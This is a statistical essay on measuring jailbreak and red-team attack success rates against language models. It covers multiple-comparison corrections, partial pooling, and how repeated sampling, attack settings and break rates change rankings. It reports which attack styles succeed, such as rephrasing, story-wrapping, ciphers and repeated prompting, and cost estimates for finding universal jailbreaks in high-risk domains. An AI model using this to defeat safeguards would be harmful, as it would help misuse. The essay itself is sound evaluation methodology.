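Four recent evaluations used multilevel models, but they pooled different things. "Pooled" here means that the model estimated a spread for the effects.

| Evaluation | Pooled | Not pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, agent example | Systems, difficulty levels, tasks | Effect of reasoning effort for each system and difficulty level |
| Feffer and colleagues | Risk domains, instruction templates, target systems | Specificity, length, examples and definitions in the instructions |
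| Ford and colleagues | Prompts, raters | Systems, modality, language, attack strategy, harm category and their interactions |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Tasks, effect of AI access on each task, participants | Analysis of progress through the steps of each task |

None of them pools interactions between harm category and attack type, which matter most for a sparse red-team table.

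Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, mainly citing statistics textbooks in support. Their first two examples have between 257 and 6,768 items per group. The third is closer to that small scale, with about ten attempts per task by several systems on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved, so a model that let success rates vary more from task to task fitted better than a plain binomial one. This finding is useful for red teams, whose prompts may also work every time or not at all. But the better fit does not show that estimates from ten attempts are accurate. Testing their accuracy would require comparing them with results from many more attempts.

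They treat two systems as equivalent if one posterior interval lies entirely inside the other, which would be risky in a sparse table. In the earlier pooled results, cell H's interval of 7–30% contains cell A's interval of 14–26%, so the two cells would count as equivalent even though H had only four trials. They also argue that a multilevel model needs no separate correction for the number of comparisons, but advocates of table-wide error control dispute this.

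Feffer and colleagues had far more data. They rewrote five real sets of red-team instructions to cover three risk domains at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and ran them on five systems, and 20,812 of the results were usable. Their model found that both the vaguest and the most detailed descriptions of a risk led to more successful attacks than those in between. It had no interactions, however, so it assumed that detail has the same effect in every risk domain. The raw rates suggest otherwise:

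| Risk domain | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detail reduced success in two domains, and Feffer and colleagues point out that the rise in success at the highest level of detail came only from psychological harm. A model with an interaction between domain and detail would have estimated these differences directly and given a wider uncertainty interval for the average effect of detail. The finding that examples in the instructions increase success has a similar weakness. Whether the instructions contained examples depended on which of five original texts they came from, so the comparison is between only five texts, even though the team ran thousands of attacks.

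Ford and colleagues included interactions in their model of 52,272 ratings of whether an attack had succeeded. The model had separate effects for every combination of system, modality (text alone or text with an image) and language, and it let the effects of attack strategy and harm category vary by language. These effects had a wide fixed prior, so a strategy with few prompts kept nearly its full observed effect. The strategy with the highest estimated odds of success was "other", which had only seven prompts. Its odds were 3.5 times those of the reference strategy, with an interval from 0.9 to 13. Role-play, with 127 prompts, came second at 2.2 times. In a rough calculation, estimating the spread of strategy effects instead of fixing it moves "other" about halfway towards the average, level with role-play.

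In the biology trial, pooling made it possible to predict the effect of language model access on an untested task. The estimated effect varied across the five laboratory tasks, and the multilevel model treated the effects as draws from one distribution. For a new task, it predicted that people with access would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate drop in success and a large increase. The prediction also assumes that the new task resembles the other five.

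## The case for limiting false findings across the whole table

Suppose again that a table has 121 cells with 24 trials each, and that every cell has the same true rate of 18.65%. An analyst who tests each cell at the usual 5% level will flag any cell with nine or more successes as worse than average. Each cell has a 2.4% chance of reaching nine, so the analyst should expect about three false findings and has a 95% chance of at least one. A developer might then assign engineers to fix three weaknesses that don't exist.

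On this view, the analyst should limit how often flagged cells are false findings, counting every cell searched. A test at the 5% level has a 5% error rate for a cell chosen in advance, but the analyst picked these cells because they stood out in a search of the whole table. The limit should also hold whatever the true success rates are, so that readers don't have to accept a model of how much the cells resemble one another.

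### Three procedures

All three procedures start from a p-value for each cell. Here, the p-value is the probability of getting at least as many successes as the cell had if its true rate equaled a reference rate, such as the overall rate.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding, at or below an acceptable level α. It flags a cell only if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of cells. Each cell that is no worse than the reference rate then has at most an α/m chance of a false flag. These chances add up to at most α across the table, so the probability of at least one false flag is also at most α.

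Holm's procedure limits the same error but can flag more cells. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m−1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. To see why this works, suppose m₀ cells have true success rates no higher than the reference rate. When the procedure reaches the first of them, it has flagged at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ cells has a p-value that low is at most α.

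The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. As Durand, Junge and colleagues (2019), in *DiscreteFDR*, state the rule, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most

kα/m

and flags the k cells with the smallest p-values. At a threshold t, chance alone should produce at most about mt flags. If k cells fall below the threshold, the false share is roughly mt/k, and the rule keeps this at or below α.

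Suppose four of eight cells have p-values of 0.001, 0.007, 0.012 and 0.020, and the rest are above 0.2. At α = 5%, Bonferroni flags one cell, Holm flags two and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The longer list is more useful to a developer who has the resources to investigate an occasional false lead.

### The eight cells

These are the p-values for the constructed table, with the overall rate of 18.7% as the reference. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0063 for every cell.

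| Cell | Successes / trials | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 / 5 | 0.048 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| E | 6 / 20 | 0.16 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| C | 9 / 40 | 0.33 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| A | 24 / 120 | 0.39 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| B | 12 / 80 | 0.84 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| D | 3 / 24 | 0.85 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| F | 0 / 12 | 1.00 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0 / 4 | 1.00 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

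G looks significant on its own, but none of the three procedures flags it. Its Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 0.39, found by multiplying the original p-value by eight, which is equivalent to dividing the threshold by eight. Benjamini–Hochberg would flag G only if the false discovery rate were set at 39% or higher. All three procedures would have flagged G if it had four successes instead of three.

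Testing G against the overall rate is a simplification, because that rate includes G's own trials. The other seven cells have 54 successes in 300 trials, or 18.0%, and testing G against that rate lowers its p-value to 0.044. This test treats 18.0% as exact, although it is also an estimate. Fisher's exact test compares G with the other 300 trials and allows for chance in both, giving a p-value of 0.047. The simplification makes little difference here, but it would matter more for A, which supplies 39% of the trials in its own reference rate.

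The reference rate also determines what a flag means. These tests compare G with the rest of the table, not with an acceptable rate. If the developer wanted every attack success rate to be below 5%, G's p-value against that standard would be 0.0012, or 0.009 after Bonferroni correction. G would then count as a finding even though the tests don't show that it is worse than the other cells.

### When cells depend on one another

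Success rates tend to be correlated across cells that share prompts. If the phishing prompts in a benchmark happen to be easy, every attack will look strong on phishing.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any such dependence, because the chance of making at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances. But they can be far too strict. If the 11 cells in each row of a 121-cell table always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 11 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold would be 11 times lower than necessary. Arawjo makes this complaint about language-model evaluations, where analysts often apply Bonferroni to comparisons that share test items.

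Benjamini–Hochberg is valid if the p-values are independent or have a technical form of positive dependence, which shared prompts will often produce. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure handles other kinds of dependence by dividing each Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of cells. This divisor is 2.7 for eight cells and 5.4 for 121. *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) adapts the method to counts.

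Dependence between trials within the same cell can make the p-values too small, and none of these procedures corrects for that.

### Cells that no result can flag

With 121 cells, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004. If all four attacks succeed in a cell with four trials, the p-value at a reference rate of 18.7% is 0.187⁴, or 0.0012, which is about three times the threshold. No result in a four-trial cell could therefore count as a finding. A cell with five trials could pass, but only if all five attacks succeeded.

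Flagging a cell as unusually safe is even harder. A result of no successes in n trials has a p-value of 0.813ⁿ, which falls below 0.0004 only when n is at least 38. In a benchmark with 24 trials per cell, no cell could qualify.

Larger cells have a milder form of the problem, because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 24 trials, 12 successes give a p-value of 0.0005, just above the threshold, so a cell needs 13 to be flagged. The chance of a false flag anywhere in the table is then about 1.2%, well below the 5% the analyst was willing to accept. This stricter cutoff reduces power, the probability of detecting a real difference. A cell with a true rate of 40%, more than twice the average, would reach 13 successes only 11% of the time. At a true rate of 60%, it would do so 79% of the time.

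An analyst can recover some of this power by leaving out of m any cell whose smallest possible p-value is above the threshold, because its test can't produce a false finding. Tarone turned this into a procedure in 1990, and *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) sets it out formally. For each whole number k, the analyst counts the cells that could reach a p-value of α/k. The threshold is α/k for the smallest k where the count is no more than k. If 61 of the 121 cells had four trials and 60 had 24, the threshold would rise from 0.05/121 to 0.05/60, and a 24-trial cell would need 12 successes to pass instead of 13.

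Excluding these cells is legitimate because the smallest possible p-value depends on a cell's number of trials and the reference rate, not on how its attacks turned out. Dropping cells because they had few successes would invalidate the correction. The report should also list the excluded cells as untestable, since excluding them does not show that they are safe.

Zhu and Guo go further and use every value that each cell's p-value can take. For G, their method adds up each cell's chance of getting a p-value of 0.048 or less. H has only a 2.2% chance, because two successes in four trials would give a p-value of 0.16 and three would give 0.022. The sum over the eight cells is a little over 0.22, which replaces the Bonferroni figure of 0.39, but G is still not a finding.

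Durand and colleagues apply a similar idea to the false discovery rate. In their toy example comparing two treatments in nine populations, ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg finds no differences at the 5% level, while their discrete version finds two. One of the nine populations has four responders among 280 people, so its p-value can take only five values, the smallest being 0.048. In 2,446 real drug-safety tests, they found that the average chance of a p-value below a small threshold t was only about t/3 when there was no real effect. Their guarantee requires independent p-values, so it may not hold for cells that share prompts.

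### Testing categories first

Another option is to test whole harm categories before individual cells. With 11 attacks and 24 trials per cell, each category has 264 trials, and the first stage has only 11 tests. A category would need 67 successes (an observed rate of 25%) to pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/11. This can reveal that a system is weak on privacy requests in general even if no privacy cell has enough trials to reach significance on its own.

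The test is much worse at finding an isolated weakness. If one cell in a category has a true rate of 60% and the other ten are average, the category will reach 67 successes only about 13% of the time, whereas a test of that cell alone would flag it 79% of the time. A red team looking for odd combinations would do badly with this method as its only screen. Cells within a flagged category also need their own correction. If the 5% is split equally among categories, and each category's share equally among its cells, the threshold for a cell is still 0.0004.

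Some statisticians want group tests to agree with the tests of individual members. *A general consonance principle for closure tests based on p-values* modifies a group test so that it can reject the group's hypothesis only when at least one member's hypothesis can also be rejected. In a sparse red-team table, this would remove the main benefit of group tests, which is detecting a weakness spread over cells too small to flag individually.

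### Separating discovery from confirmation

A red team can also use the first table only to choose which cells to retest, then run new trials on those cells. The correction then has to cover only the retested cells. If the team retests G alone with 20 new trials, eight or more successes would be significant at the 5% level. It would get that many about 2% of the time if G's true rate is 18.7%, and 98% of the time if it is 60%.

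The Bonferroni correction also works for a shortlist. With five cells and 50 new trials each, the threshold is 0.01, which a cell needs at least 17 successes to meet. A shortlisted cell with a true rate of 40% would pass 84% of the time, compared with 11% in the original table. The shortlist needs 250 extra trials, far fewer than enlarging all 121 cells would take.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested a procedure of this kind, called JANUS, on a language model's wrong answers. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it calculates the difference in the model's error rate between questions that have the property and questions that don't. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the discovery questions to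 make decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance.

Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and that R real properties and D decoys show a difference of at least τ. JANUS estimates the false share at that threshold as

(L/K) × D / R

and chooses the lowest τ that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference in the same direction, of at least 10 percentage points, on the holdout questions.

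Repantis and colleagues ran three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first, they built 160 questions so that some required a longer chain of table lookups. The error rate was 65% on those and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of them related to the long chains. In the other two audits, which used samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, gave identical results in all three audits.

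They then shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding had to be false. In the discovery stage, JANUS found at least one property in 10% to 23% of the shuffled audits, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 7% for Benjamini–Hochberg. After the holdout check, these rates fell to 3% to 9% for JANUS and under 2% for Benjamini–Hochberg. JANUS does worse partly because it uses a limited number of decoys. If none shows a large difference, the estimated false share is zero, even though chance could have produced a large difference. In the worst case, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the discovery-stage rate from 23% to 10%. Red teams may as well use Benjamini–Hochberg with a confirmation step, which is simpler and raised fewer false alarms.

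The holdout check was useful with either method. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, 20 of 34 candidate properties showed a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery questions. Only one passed an uncorrected test, and its difference fell from 36 points on the discovery questions to 5 on the holdout questions.

But JANUS rarely confirmed real differences of moderate size. When Repantis and colleagues planted a 15-point difference in simulated data, the procedure confirmed it in 4% to 10% of runs. For the procedure to confirm a difference in 80% of runs, the difference had to be about 36 points in two of the designs and 46 in the third. These designs had 55 to 80 discovery questions, about half of them with the planted property. Most red-team cells are smaller, and splitting their trials in half would make real differences even harder to confirm, so new trials are a better way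 to confirm them.

### Who decides how many tests there are

The set of tests that a correction covers is called the family. G's p-value is 0.048 if G is the only cell tested and 0.39 if the family is the whole table, but the number of other cells doesn't affect how easily attacks succeed in G. In a benchmark with 121 cells for each of eight systems, a 24-trial cell needs 13 successes to count as a finding if the family is one system's cells and 14 if it is all 968 cells. A developer could make a weakness less likely to count as a finding by adding irrelevant cells to the table.

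Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that the frequentist theory behind these corrections can't distinguish relevant adjustments from irrelevant ones. They add in *Authors’ reply to ‘Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs’* (2019) that any collection of tests seems as valid to adjust for as any other. They prefer Bayesian posterior probabilities, which they say do make the distinction. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, attribute the controversy to context and the costs of errors instead. They allow that skipping formal adjustment may be defensible in a study with one focused question.

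For a red team, the most sensible family is probably the set of cells from which someone will pick the worst to act on. If one team fixes phishing problems and another fixes privacy problems, each could treat its own cells as a family, but if a single manager picks the ten worst cells in the whole table, the family is the whole table. The red team should choose the family before testing, because otherwise an analyst can pick whichever one gives the preferred answer.

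### The reply that partial pooling already corrects

*Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) argues that most of these corrections are unnecessary if the analyst uses a multilevel model. A correction widens the interval around each estimate without changing the estimate. For G, Bonferroni widens the Clopper–Pearson interval from 15–95% to 7–98% around the same estimate of 60%. Partial pooling in a multilevel model moves the estimate to about 24%. With either method, the interval includes the overall rate, so the analyst doesn't claim that G differs from it, but the pooled estimate is more useful for planning.

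They show how pooling makes claims harder to reach. Suppose two groups have the same sampling error σ, and true values vary between groups with standard deviation τ. The pooled difference between them, measured in its own standard errors, equals the unpooled one multiplied by

1 / √(1 + σ²/τ²)

For cells with 24 trials, σ is about 8 percentage points, and the moment estimate of τ for the constructed table was 6.3. The factor is then 0.62, so two cells must differ by 3.2 standard errors, instead of 1.96, before the model supports a claim that they differ. The Bonferroni threshold is 3.1 for the 28 possible pairs of eight cells. It rises to 4.5 for the 7,260 pairs of 121 cells, while the pooled model's threshold stays at 3.2 unless the estimate of τ changes.

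Gelman and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data modelled on a test-coaching experiment in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. In 47% of 1,000 simulations, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference between schools, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. The significant differences had the right sign 63% of the time with separate estimates and 89% of the time with the multilevel model.

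When groups truly differ a lot, pooling changes little. Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, where differences are large relative to the noise, and their model supported more claims than a false discovery correction did.

They also object to the hypothesis behind many corrections, that a difference is exactly zero, and would prefer to limit errors in the sign and size of differences. This objection is weaker here because the tests are one-sided. A false finding is a cell flagged as worse than average when it is average or better, and many cells in a real table will be better than average.

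Luettgau and colleagues reject corrections for multiple comparisons in HiBayES because a single model estimates all the parameters simultaneously. That reason is insufficient, since an ordinary regression with a separate fixed effect for every cell also estimates everything at once and has the same multiple-comparisons problem as separate tests. Protection against false findings comes from shrinkage, so it covers only the effects that the model pools. Their agent example does not pool the effects of reasoning effort, so comparisons among those effects get little protection.

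### What a multilevel model does not guarantee

The reply depends on the model being right. In the blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, Gelman (2016) simulated a million comparisons in which the true effects varied half as much as the sampling error. Separate 95% intervals excluded zero 73,774 times, and 14% of those estimates had the wrong sign. Bayesian intervals excluded zero only 62 times, and the average estimate among those 62 was almost exactly right. But the analysis used the same distribution of effects that had generated the data. Gelman points out that Bayesian intervals are calibrated on average over the prior and generally have problems if the real effects follow a different distribution.

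In the eight-schools simulation, the model estimated the spread from eight groups. Of its few significant differences, 11% had the wrong sign, compared with the 2.5% or less expected if the true spread were known. A model that overestimates the spread shrinks estimates too little and produces more false findings.

Intervals that are right on average over many cells are also not guaranteed to be right for one particular set of true rates. Suppose G's true rate is 60% and the analyst uses the earlier prior weight of 37 trials. Even if all five attacks succeeded, the upper end of G's 95% interval would be only about 43%, so the interval would miss the true rate whatever the result. Bonferroni's limit on false alarms holds for every set of true rates, but it does not limit misses in the same way. With eight cells, it would flag a five-trial cell with a true rate of 60% only about a third of the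 time.

In *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019) examined this question for ecologists, who often rely on partial pooling instead of corrections. They concluded that hierarchical Bayesian models are "not immune to issues of multiplicity" and proposed an index for judging whether an analysis is likely to keep the family-wise error rate below its target without a correction.

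Simulation is a more direct check. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes running simulations before the trial to set the threshold for a Bayesian claim, so that the family-wise error rate stays below the required level. A red team could simulate tables with its own trial counts and the same true rate in every cell, fit the model to each table, and count how often the model flags a cell. It should repeat this with a few truly bad cells added, because they increase the estimated spread, which weakens the shrinkage of all the other cells.

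A multilevel model also can't account for comparisons left outside it. An analyst might split the results by language, then by prompt length, then by attack family, and report whichever split looks most striking. Each model may be sound, but none adjusts for the analyst having picked it from several. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the same problem can arise even when researchers run only one analysis, if different data would have led them to choose a different one. In a 2014 post, *In one of life's horrible ironies*, Gelman acknowledged the tension between this paper and the 2012 one, and said he now spent lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons.

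In their 2012 paper, Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey finding that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They counted 20 comparisons that the researcher could plausibly have made, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. They accept that a correction may not be a bad idea there, because real differences in sex ratios are tiny. A table of harms, attacks and transformations has several crossed factors, and they warn against treating such a table as one set of interchangeable groups. They say that these structures need further work.

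### Combining pooling with a false discovery limit

An analyst can use information from related cells and still limit false findings. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) does this for studies that estimate each p-value by comparing a result with a limited number of reference samples, drawn under the assumption of no effect. In red teaming, a developer testing a new version of a system might use repeated runs of the unmodified system as the reference samples.

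If k of m reference samples are at least as extreme as the observed result, the usual estimate of the p-value is (k+1)/(m+1). This estimate can't be lower than 1/(m+1), so passing a threshold of 0.0004 requires more than 2,400 reference samples per cell. Perets and Mannor cite guidelines that suggest about 10,000 samples per hypothesis when testing 1,000 hypotheses at a false discovery rate of 5%.

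They work directly with the count instead of estimating the p-value. If there is no effect, each count from 0 to m has probability 1/(m+1). If there is an effect, low counts are more likely, and a beta distribution describes how much more. Comparing the two gives the probability that a particular finding would be false. Their model also lets the prior probability of no effect vary smoothly between related hypotheses, so evidence about one affects its neighbours. They report that each change reduces the number of reference samples needed, and that using both reduces it further.

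Perets and Mannor offer two ways to choose findings. The first uses information from neighbours only to make a shortlist. It then ranks the shortlist by each hypothesis's own probability of being a false finding, calculated without its neighbours, and accepts as many as possible while keeping the average of those probabilities below the limit. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate even if the model of which hypotheses are related is wrong, though a bad model makes it miss more real effects. The second uses the neighbours in the ranking itself. It finds more when the model is right, but its false discovery rate can exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much one result can shift the fitted model.

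The first rule would suit a red team that suspects its cells are related but doesn't want its error rate to depend on that being true. However, Perets and Mannor address a shortage of reference samples. Running the unmodified system more times would not add attack attempts to a cell that has only four.

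## The case against ranking cells by success rate

The methods described so far differ in how they estimate a cell's true rate, but they all assume that a cell with a higher rate is a bigger problem. Two objections to that assumption would remain even if every cell had a million trials. First, two cells' rates may measure different things, in which case it means little that one is higher. Second, attackers look for an attack that works and keep using it, rather than picking attacks at random, so a cell's average rate may not matter much to them.

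### Rates that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires that each observed rate measure the probability it stands for, so the test prompts have to represent the harm in question and the judge has to apply the intended criterion.

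Cells C and E in the constructed table had rates of 22.5% and 30%. Suppose the red team tried each prompt in C once and each prompt in E three times, and counted an E prompt as a success if any of the three attempts worked. If E's prompts are all equally hard, its 30% corresponds to about 11% per attempt, about half of C's rate. The order could also flip if E's judge counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, while C's counted only usable instructions.

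Differences in prompts can be just as misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the set's ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one of them would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate in that category is therefore poor evidence that a system is unsafe.

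Partial pooling can't fix any of this, because it would pull E's rate towards an average of unlike quantities. The problem is often smaller within a single table, though. The attacks in the MLCommons benchmark are all single prompts built from one pool of seeds, so the rates for two attacks on the same hazard are fairly comparable. Rates for different hazards are harder to compare, because their prompts may not be equally harmful or difficult.

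### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

It is easy to miss that two success rates are based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The second method generated one response per prompt, while the first generated 392, eight from each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

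They then ran their own experiment on two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. They sent 100 harmful prompts to each version 49 times at each of the 49 settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at almost every setting. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, which controls how random responses are. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but fewer had almost no chance of succeeding. Over 49 attempts, even a small chance per attempt often produces a success. Two settings with the same average rate can therefore offer very different protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

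Repeating a prompt can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack applied, 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study tested 17 attack methods on the same model with about 50 attempts each, and the best method reached 88%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and some of the 160 prompts were harmless.

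In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed a ranking of two attacks by changing how many responses each could collect per request. They tested the attacks on a small open-weight model with 50 harmful requests. An attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded on 64% of them, and one that wraps the request in a story succeeded on 32%. But the rephrasing attack could collect up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack got one. When each could collect at most five, the rephrasing attack succeeded on 16% and the story attack on 66%. The change also cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

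### Attackers choose what works

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that all m attempts fail is (1−p)^m. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^m

If a cell's true success rate is 2%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At higher rates, repeated attempts leave little difference between cells. Cells B and E had observed rates of 15% and 30%. If those were their true rates, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in B and a 99.9% chance in E. Ranking E above B therefore matters little if the developer is worried about an attacker who can try 20 times.

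The formula assumes that every prompt in the cell has the same chance of success. In each row below, the average success rate for a single attempt is 2%, but the prompts differ in how hard they are.

| Prompts in the cell | Share broken after 10 attempts each | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 2% of the time | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Half succeed 4% of the time, half never | 17% | 49% | 50% |
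| One in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rest never | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Variation between prompts always lowers the share broken after repeated attempts, because some of the extra attempts go to prompts that have already succeeded or never will. The 87% is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request. For an attacker who would accept an answer to any request in the cell and draws a new one at random each time, 87% is right in all three rows.

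Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular tool for running models. Their strictest automated judge had found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 it found at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal manual check, the share was about 42%.

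That result fits two different situations. If all 50 requests had the same chance of being broken, it would be about 0.7% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts at each would break nearly all of them. If half were easy to break and the other half impossible, 1,000 attempts at each would still break only half. Nguyen and colleagues propose plotting the share of requests broken against the number of attempts, which would help distinguish the two situations.

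### What one success proves

Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their criticism to red teaming that only aims to find out whether a harmful behaviour is possible, since a single example shows that it is and no rate is needed. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If a procedure has a probability ε of producing a false finding, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε. With ε at 5%, the odds rise twentyfold. On this view, cell G needs attention because three attacks worked, whether its true success rate is 60% or 20%.

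But this gives a developer no order in which to fix things. Six of the eight cells in the constructed table have at least one success, so all six have a proven weakness.

A single success proves that the system can fail, but it can also be evidence that the success rate is low. In one of Kaur's examples, the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and one of 520 prompts succeeds. We would expect about five successes at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so seeing only one multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about seven.

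### Reporting the best, the average and the union

Many attacks have settings, such as the wording of a template or the number of rounds, and papers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, recommend reporting the rate for every setting tested, along with the best rate, the average rate and the union coverage. Union coverage is the share of prompts that at least one setting broke. They also define a variant sensitivity measure:

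(best rate − average rate) / best rate

It is zero if all settings work equally well, and close to one if only one setting works.

They tested 36 settings of an attack that disguises requests with a cipher, using 100 prompts on each of three small open-weight models:

| Model | Best setting | Average setting | Union of all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
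| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

A defender who saw only the 17% success rate for Llama-3.1-8B would not know that the attack had succeeded on 43 of the 100 prompts under at least one setting. The best setting's success rate is also a poor guide to a typical setting's, since the sensitivity measure was at least 0.80 for all three models.

Each of these numbers depends on which settings the testers included. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings never worked. Leaving them out would raise the average from 16% to 27% without any change in the model or the attack. Union coverage can only rise as testers add settings, and some of the rise may come from the extra attempts, so a fair comparison would also run the best setting 36 times.

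In small cells, the winner's curse also makes the best observed rate much less reliable than the average. Suppose a red team tries ten attacks five times each, and all ten have a true success rate of 18.7%. The average over the 50 trials has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, while the best attack's observed rate will be about 48% on average. The overestimate is small with 100 prompts per setting, but in a sparse cell the best attack's observed rate would mostly reflect luck. The red team would need to rerun that attack on new prompts before reporting its rate.

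### Counting scenarios that ever break

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two measures of attack success against Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts on each scenario. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that worked, and the break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Reflection AI warns against using the attack success rate to judge whether the model can be broken at all, because the attacker explores many dead ends by design.

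In tests of Beam, attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. Yet the attacker broke most of the scenarios in cyber offence, influence operations, general harmful content and attacks hidden in documents or web pages, and fewer than half in biology and chemistry. Someone who saw only the share of successful attempts would have had little reason to expect this.

The same attack success rate can correspond to very different break rates. In a hypothetical test with 50 scenarios and 200 attempts on each, 30 successes give an attack success rate of 0.3%. The break rate is 60% if those successes fall in 30 different scenarios, but 2% if they all fall in one, in which case the developer has a single problem to fix.

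Break rates rise with the number of attempts per scenario. A cell whose scenarios got 200 attempts each will look weaker than an equally safe cell whose scenarios got 20, so break rates are comparable only at the same number of attempts. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses will flag at least one of 200 safe responses about 98% of the time, so someone has to read the responses behind each break.

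Break rates don't solve the problem of small cells either. If the attacker breaks 20 of 50 scenarios, the Wilson interval for the break rate is 28–54%, even though the test took up to 10,000 attempts. More attempts would show more reliably which of these 50 scenarios can be broken, but reducing the uncertainty about others like them requires testing more scenarios.

### The cost of a reliable break

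A developer could instead estimate how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. In June and July 2026, they tested systems from four companies with 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known techniques and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. They call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, which means an attacker can reuse it.

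Their cost estimate imagines an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time. The attacker first tests each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and runs about a hundred tests on the rest to confirm that they are reliable. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works

The estimate goes up if the working attacks are near-copies of one another, because a cluster of copies is harder to find than the same number of unrelated attacks.

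| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Finding a universal attack cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting an attack that works in several domains only once. Timm and colleagues found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain.

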